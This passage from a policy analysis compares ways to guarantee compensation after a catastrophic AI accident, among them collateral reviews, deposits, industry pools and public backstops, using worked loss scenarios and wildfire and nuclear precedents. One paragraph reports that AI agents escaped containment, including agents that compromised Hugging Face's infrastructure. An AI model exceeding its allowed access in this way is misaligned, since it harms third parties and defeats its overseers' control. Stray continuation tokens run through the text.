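The $8.1 billion is the loss with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year, on the more extreme of the two loss curves used earlier. Assuming that victims recover nothing else is reasonable if the accident ends the developer's business. A developer that survived with as much cash as Anthropic had after going public could pay the whole $10 billion itself.

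### A sudden $10 billion loss

Under quarterly review, the regulator holds only $0.5 billion when the accident happens, so $9.5 billion goes unpaid. It would have discovered the shortfall in month 9, a month too late. Monthly reviews would also have failed, because a review at the end of month 7 would have brought in the money in the middle of month 9.

If the law requires a review before release, the developer must post $8.1 billion before selling the new model. That leaves $1.9 billion unpaid. In a year without an accident, the developer would hold $0.5 billion for six months and $8.1 billion for the other six, which would cost $172 million.

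A standing deposit of $8.1 billion, in place from the first month, leaves the same $1.9 billion gap but costs $324 million a year. The extra $152 million pays for protection during the first half of the year. If the new model caused $3 billion of harm during testing in month 6, the standing deposit would cover all of it, while a developer still awaiting its pre-release review would have posted only $0.5 billion.

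Accidents can happen before release. LawAI (2026) reports that within a few weeks that summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. The failures included the July breach in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. A smaller deposit for the testing period, like the one discussed earlier, would be a cheaper remedy than a full standing deposit, since holding $3 billion for one month costs $10 million.

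The standing deposit also depends on someone choosing the right amount before the new model exists. If the legislature had guessed $4 billion at the start of the year, $6 billion of the loss would go unpaid. A review before release, by contrast, can use tests of the finished model.

Each member's deposit in the pool costs it $80 million a year, about a quarter of the cost of the standing deposit. But the pool provides more than the standing deposit only if all four of the other developers pay, in which case it covers the full $10 billion. Victims get $8 billion if three pay, $6 billion if two pay, and $2 billion if none does. One disaster could weaken all the members at once, so it is plausible that only two, or none, would pay.

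The pool would be much stronger if it could use all five deposits for any member's accident, as a clearing house uses its default fund. The full $10 billion would then be available in month 8, at the same yearly cost. But the four surviving developers would have no deposits to cover accidents involving their own models until each had put in another $2 billion.

### How long victims wait

The table shows how much money would be available to victims at different times after the accident.

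| Arrangement | After one month | After one year | After four years | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly review | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Review before release | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Standing deposit | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Pool, all four others pay | $2 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | None |
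| Pool, three others pay | $2 billion | $3.5 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |

Even when every member pays, the pool provides less money than the deposit until the last installment arrives, four years after the accident. It could borrow against the promised installments to pay victims sooner, but only if lenders trusted the other developers to pay.

California's wildfire fund, which covers fires caused by the state's three large investor-owned electric utilities, can borrow in this way. It would back its bonds with a charge on about 11.5 million electricity customers, which raises $902.4 million a year until 2036, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026). An AI pool has no captive customers to charge, so lenders would probably want a bank guarantee or a government promise.

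Victims who depend on a bankrupt company can wait much longer. PG&E, a California utility, filed for bankruptcy after its power lines caused several large wildfires. The Fire Victim Trust (2026), created in 2020 through the bankruptcy to pay people harmed by fires in 2015, 2017 and 2018, made its final payment on October 14, 2026. Victims received 71.25% of their awards, or about $14 billion of $19.6 billion. If victims of the AI accident recovered the same share of the $9.5 billion left unpaid under quarterly review, they would eventually collect about $6.8 billion, but some might wait eight years or more. Even that may be optimistic, because a government might halt the AI developer's models, whereas PG&E could keep selling electricity.

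Having money ready does not guarantee quick payment either. The Eaton Fire, near Los Angeles, began on January 7, 2025. The utility involved, Southern California Edison, did not open its early settlement program until late October. By the end of June 2026, almost 18 months after the fire, more than 11,000 survivors had submitted claims, and the program had paid about 1,800 claimants a total of $272 million. The wildfire fund held about $15 billion at that time, so a shortage of money in the fund does not explain the delay.

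One reason is that the fund reimburses the utility instead of paying victims directly. The fund's administrator had to agree to advance money to Edison so the company could settle claims early without running short of cash. An AI escrow should therefore pay victims directly, since a developer near bankruptcy cannot pay first and wait for reimbursement. It should also have claims staff ready beforehand, as nuclear insurers did at Three Mile Island.

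### A sudden $66 billion loss

Suppose the accident costs $66 billion. On the same curve, losses have a 0.01% chance of exceeding that amount in any given year. None of the arrangements comes close to covering a loss of that size.

| Arrangement | After one month | After four years | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly review | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $65.5 billion |
| Review before release, or standing deposit | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $57.9 billion |
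| Pool, all four others pay | $2 billion | $10 billion | $56 billion |
| Pool, three others pay | $2 billion | $8 billion | $58 billion |

The difference between the pool and the deposit now matters much less than the size of both. With the deposit, victims could receive about 12 cents on the dollar fairly soon. With the pool, they would receive 3 cents at first and 15 cents after four years.

A legislature could enlarge either arrangement. A $66 billion deposit would cost the developer $2.64 billion a year. Or each pool member could deposit $13.2 billion and promise the same amount for another member's accident. This would cost each member $528 million a year, but each member that failed to pay would leave another $13.2 billion of the loss uncovered.

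Cash is best suited to covering the lower part of the loss. With a 1% annual chance of a covered event, victims would receive, on average, 9 cents for each dollar spent on holding the first $8.1 billion, and less than a cent for each dollar spent on holding the next $57.9 billion.

Victims whose losses were not covered would probably have to wait for politicians to act. In October 2026, eight years after the last of the PG&E fires, California's governor signed a law requiring regulators to recommend by 2028 how utilities could cover the roughly 30% of losses that victims had not recovered, according to FireRescue1's *Calif. governor signs bill ordering study on compensating PG&E wildfire victims* (2026). Those victims may therefore wait ten years for a recommendation that the state might not adopt.

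### A loss that builds over a year

Periodic review works much better when harm is gradual. Lawsuits over deaths, which Trout and colleagues count among the most severe AI incidents of 2025, arrive one at a time. Suppose such claims against the developer grow by $2.5 billion a quarter and reach $10 billion after a year. At each review, the regulator asks for enough to cover the losses so far plus another quarter of losses at the same pace, and the money arrives a month and a half later.

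| Review | Losses so far | Total collateral required | Losses when the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Month 6 | $5 billion | $7.5 billion | $6.25 billion |
| Month 9 | $7.5 billion | $10 billion | $8.75 billion |

The developer starts with $0.5 billion of collateral, so the shortfall reaches $3.25 billion just before the first call is paid. After that it never exceeds $1.25 billion, and by the end of the year the collateral covers the whole loss. The earliest victims might wait about four months before money became available, and later ones no more than a month and a half. The collateral would cost the developer about $183 million over the year. The standing deposit would cost $324 million and run out during month 10 unless the regulator topped it up. The pool's $2 billion deposit would run out during month 3, long before the other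 members' first installments arrived.

Review also limits the damage if the developer cannot pay. Suppose the developer misses the first call in the middle of month 5 and the regulator makes it withdraw the model. If the withdrawal stops the harm, the total loss is $3.75 billion, of which $3.25 billion is unpaid. This unpaid amount is about a third of the shortfall after the sudden $10 billion accident.

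All of this depends on seeing the losses as they happen. If victims took six months to discover that the model had harmed them, the month-6 review would show no losses, and the month-9 review would show $2.5 billion when actual losses had already reached $7.5 billion.

### Putting the layers together

A layered design can combine the deposit's speed with the pool's lower cost. Suppose the developer posts $8.1 billion before release, the other four developers owe up to $2 billion each for losses above that amount, and the government covers the rest of any loss up to $66 billion.

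| Layer | Most it can pay | Share of a $10 billion loss | Share of a $66 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's deposit | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Other developers | $8 billion | $1.9 billion | $8 billion |
| Public backstop | $49.9 billion | None | $49.9 billion |

With the deposit, the other developers together have to pay only $1.9 billion after the $10 billion accident, so the loss is covered even if just one of them can pay its full $2 billion. This works only if the rules allow the pool to collect a missing share from the remaining members, up to each one's limit. If each member owed only its equal share, $475 million, and three failed to pay, about $1.4 billion would go unpaid.

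The rule for when the other developers start paying affects how long victims wait. Under one version of Friedman's shared liability proposal, the other developers owe nothing until the developer at fault has exhausted its ability to pay, which could take a long bankruptcy case to establish. A fixed trigger of $8.1 billion would let the pool pay first and then seek repayment from the developer at fault.

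Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could contribute information as well as money. Its agencies can run classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The government could then give insurers summary scores to help them price the lower layers.

The law should also specify what happens to each layer after an accident. After September 11, 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. Borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions of their bank loans, which halted major construction projects. If part of the $8.1 billion came from yearly insurance policies, insurers might refuse to renew any of the five developers' policies after one developer had an accident. The law could require insurers to give several months' notice so the other four had time to replace the coverage.

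A pool that has paid for one disaster may take many years to refill. The Eaton Fire alone may exhaust the California wildfire fund's original capacity of about $21 billion. The state has created another account for later fires, which may eventually receive about $18 billion but held no money in mid-2026. Once the state activates the account, utility shareholders will contribute from 2029 and customers from 2036 to 2045. The fund could borrow in the meantime, so the account has some value before those contributions arrive.

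### Questions for choosing a regime

A regulator can choose among these arrangements by asking five questions in order:

1. **Does warning precede the harm by longer than a collateral call takes?** With quarterly reviews, a call can take up to four and a half months: three until the next review and another month and a half to test the model and collect the money. In the sudden accident, the new model is on sale for less than two months before the loss, so the money must be in place before release. In the gradual case, most of the harm comes after the first review, so periodic calls can work.

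2. **Can the developer withdraw the exposure?** If it can, the regulator can start with a moderate deposit and raise it later. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the full amount is due before release.

3. **Is the worst case bounded?** Limits on what a model can reach may provide a bound. If an AI agent has access to 1,000 businesses and can do at most $8 million of damage to each, a deposit of $8 billion covers everything. No comparable limit exists for an engineered pandemic, so any deposit would cover only part of the possible loss and the law would need further layers.

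4. **Would the other firms remain solvent?** They probably would if one developer had carelessly given an agent dangerous permissions. They might not if the accident led governments to suspend every similar model. If their solvency is doubtful, the regulator should count only money they have already paid in or that a sound bank has guaranteed.

5. **Who pays above the limit?** The answer could be taxpayers, the industry or the victims themselves, but the law should say so in advance. The American terrorism insurance program, for example, limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, and Weil notes that Congress could choose a different limit for AI. The Department of Energy's nuclear contractors have a clearer guarantee than commercial reactor owners. Their liability is limited to $16.6 billion per accident, and the department can agree to cover all of it, according to the Congressional Research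 Service.

The order matters because the early answers determine how much is left for the later ones to address. If warning times are long and the developer can withdraw the model, periodic review may be enough for most losses. In the sudden accident, there is little warning, the developer's losses have no clear upper limit, and its competitors might be in trouble too. That points to a deposit before release, with a pool and a public backstop above it, even if the developer can switch the model off.

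### Early signs of failure

Each arrangement can start to fail long before an accident tests it.

| Arrangement | Early sign | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly review | The amount does not change after a major release | Collateral stays at $0.5 billion when the new model justifies $8.1 billion |
| Review before release | The regulator repeatedly grants waivers or extensions | A three-month extension in month 7 leaves $9.5 billion unpaid instead of $1.9 billion |
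| Standing deposit | The developer's own shares count toward it | A 90% fall in the share price turns $8.1 billion into about $0.8 billion |
| Pool | Members ask to pay late or cannot show that they have the cash | Each member that fails to pay removes up to $2 billion |
| Public backstop | The law names no amount, source of money or responsible official | Victims of the $66 billion loss wait for new legislation |

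A single waiver, such as a few days' extension when a bank is late with its paperwork, may be harmless, but a pattern of waivers is more worrying, especially if the regulator grants them to the weakest developers. The nuclear statute reproduced by OpenJurist lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide case by case to charge a reactor owner less than the standard yearly premium. That could keep an owner solvent after an accident but would slow payments to victims. An AI regulator with a similar power should publish each waiver, the reason for it and the amount of cover missing while it lasts.

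An unchanged amount after a major release could still be correct, since better safeguards might offset the new model's abilities. The regulator should have to publish that reasoning. If it can point only to the previous review, it has probably not assessed the new model.

The PG&E settlement shows the danger of accepting a company's own shares. The company promised victims $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in stock. At one point the stock left the victims' trust nearly $2 billion short, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*. The shares later recovered, and by the time the trust had sold the last of them, its assets were worth just over $14 billion, according to American Bankruptcy Institute's *PG&E Fire Victims Will Soon Receive Final Compensation*. Victims still received only 71.25% of their awards, mainly because the settlement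 was too small. But they bore the risk of a fall in the share price for more than three years, and shares in an AI developer that had lost its business might never recover.

A regulator could test a pool before anyone needs it by requiring each member, without warning, to pay 1% of its $2 billion promise within a few days. The money would then go back to the members. A developer that struggled to find $20 million in a normal week would be unlikely to find $500 million each year after a disaster.

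Regulators should also check what a pool counts as money. California requires its wildfire fund's administrator to report every year on how long the fund will last, and to plan for winding it up if the money is likely to run out within three years. According to the California Catastrophe Response Council's 2026 materials, the fund is not likely to run out that soon, primarily because the state created the new $18 billion account. An annual forecast is a good idea for an AI pool, but it should list cash, guaranteed promises and unsecured promises separately. Otherwise, the pool in the example could accurately advertise $10 billion of cover while having only $2 billion ready to pay.
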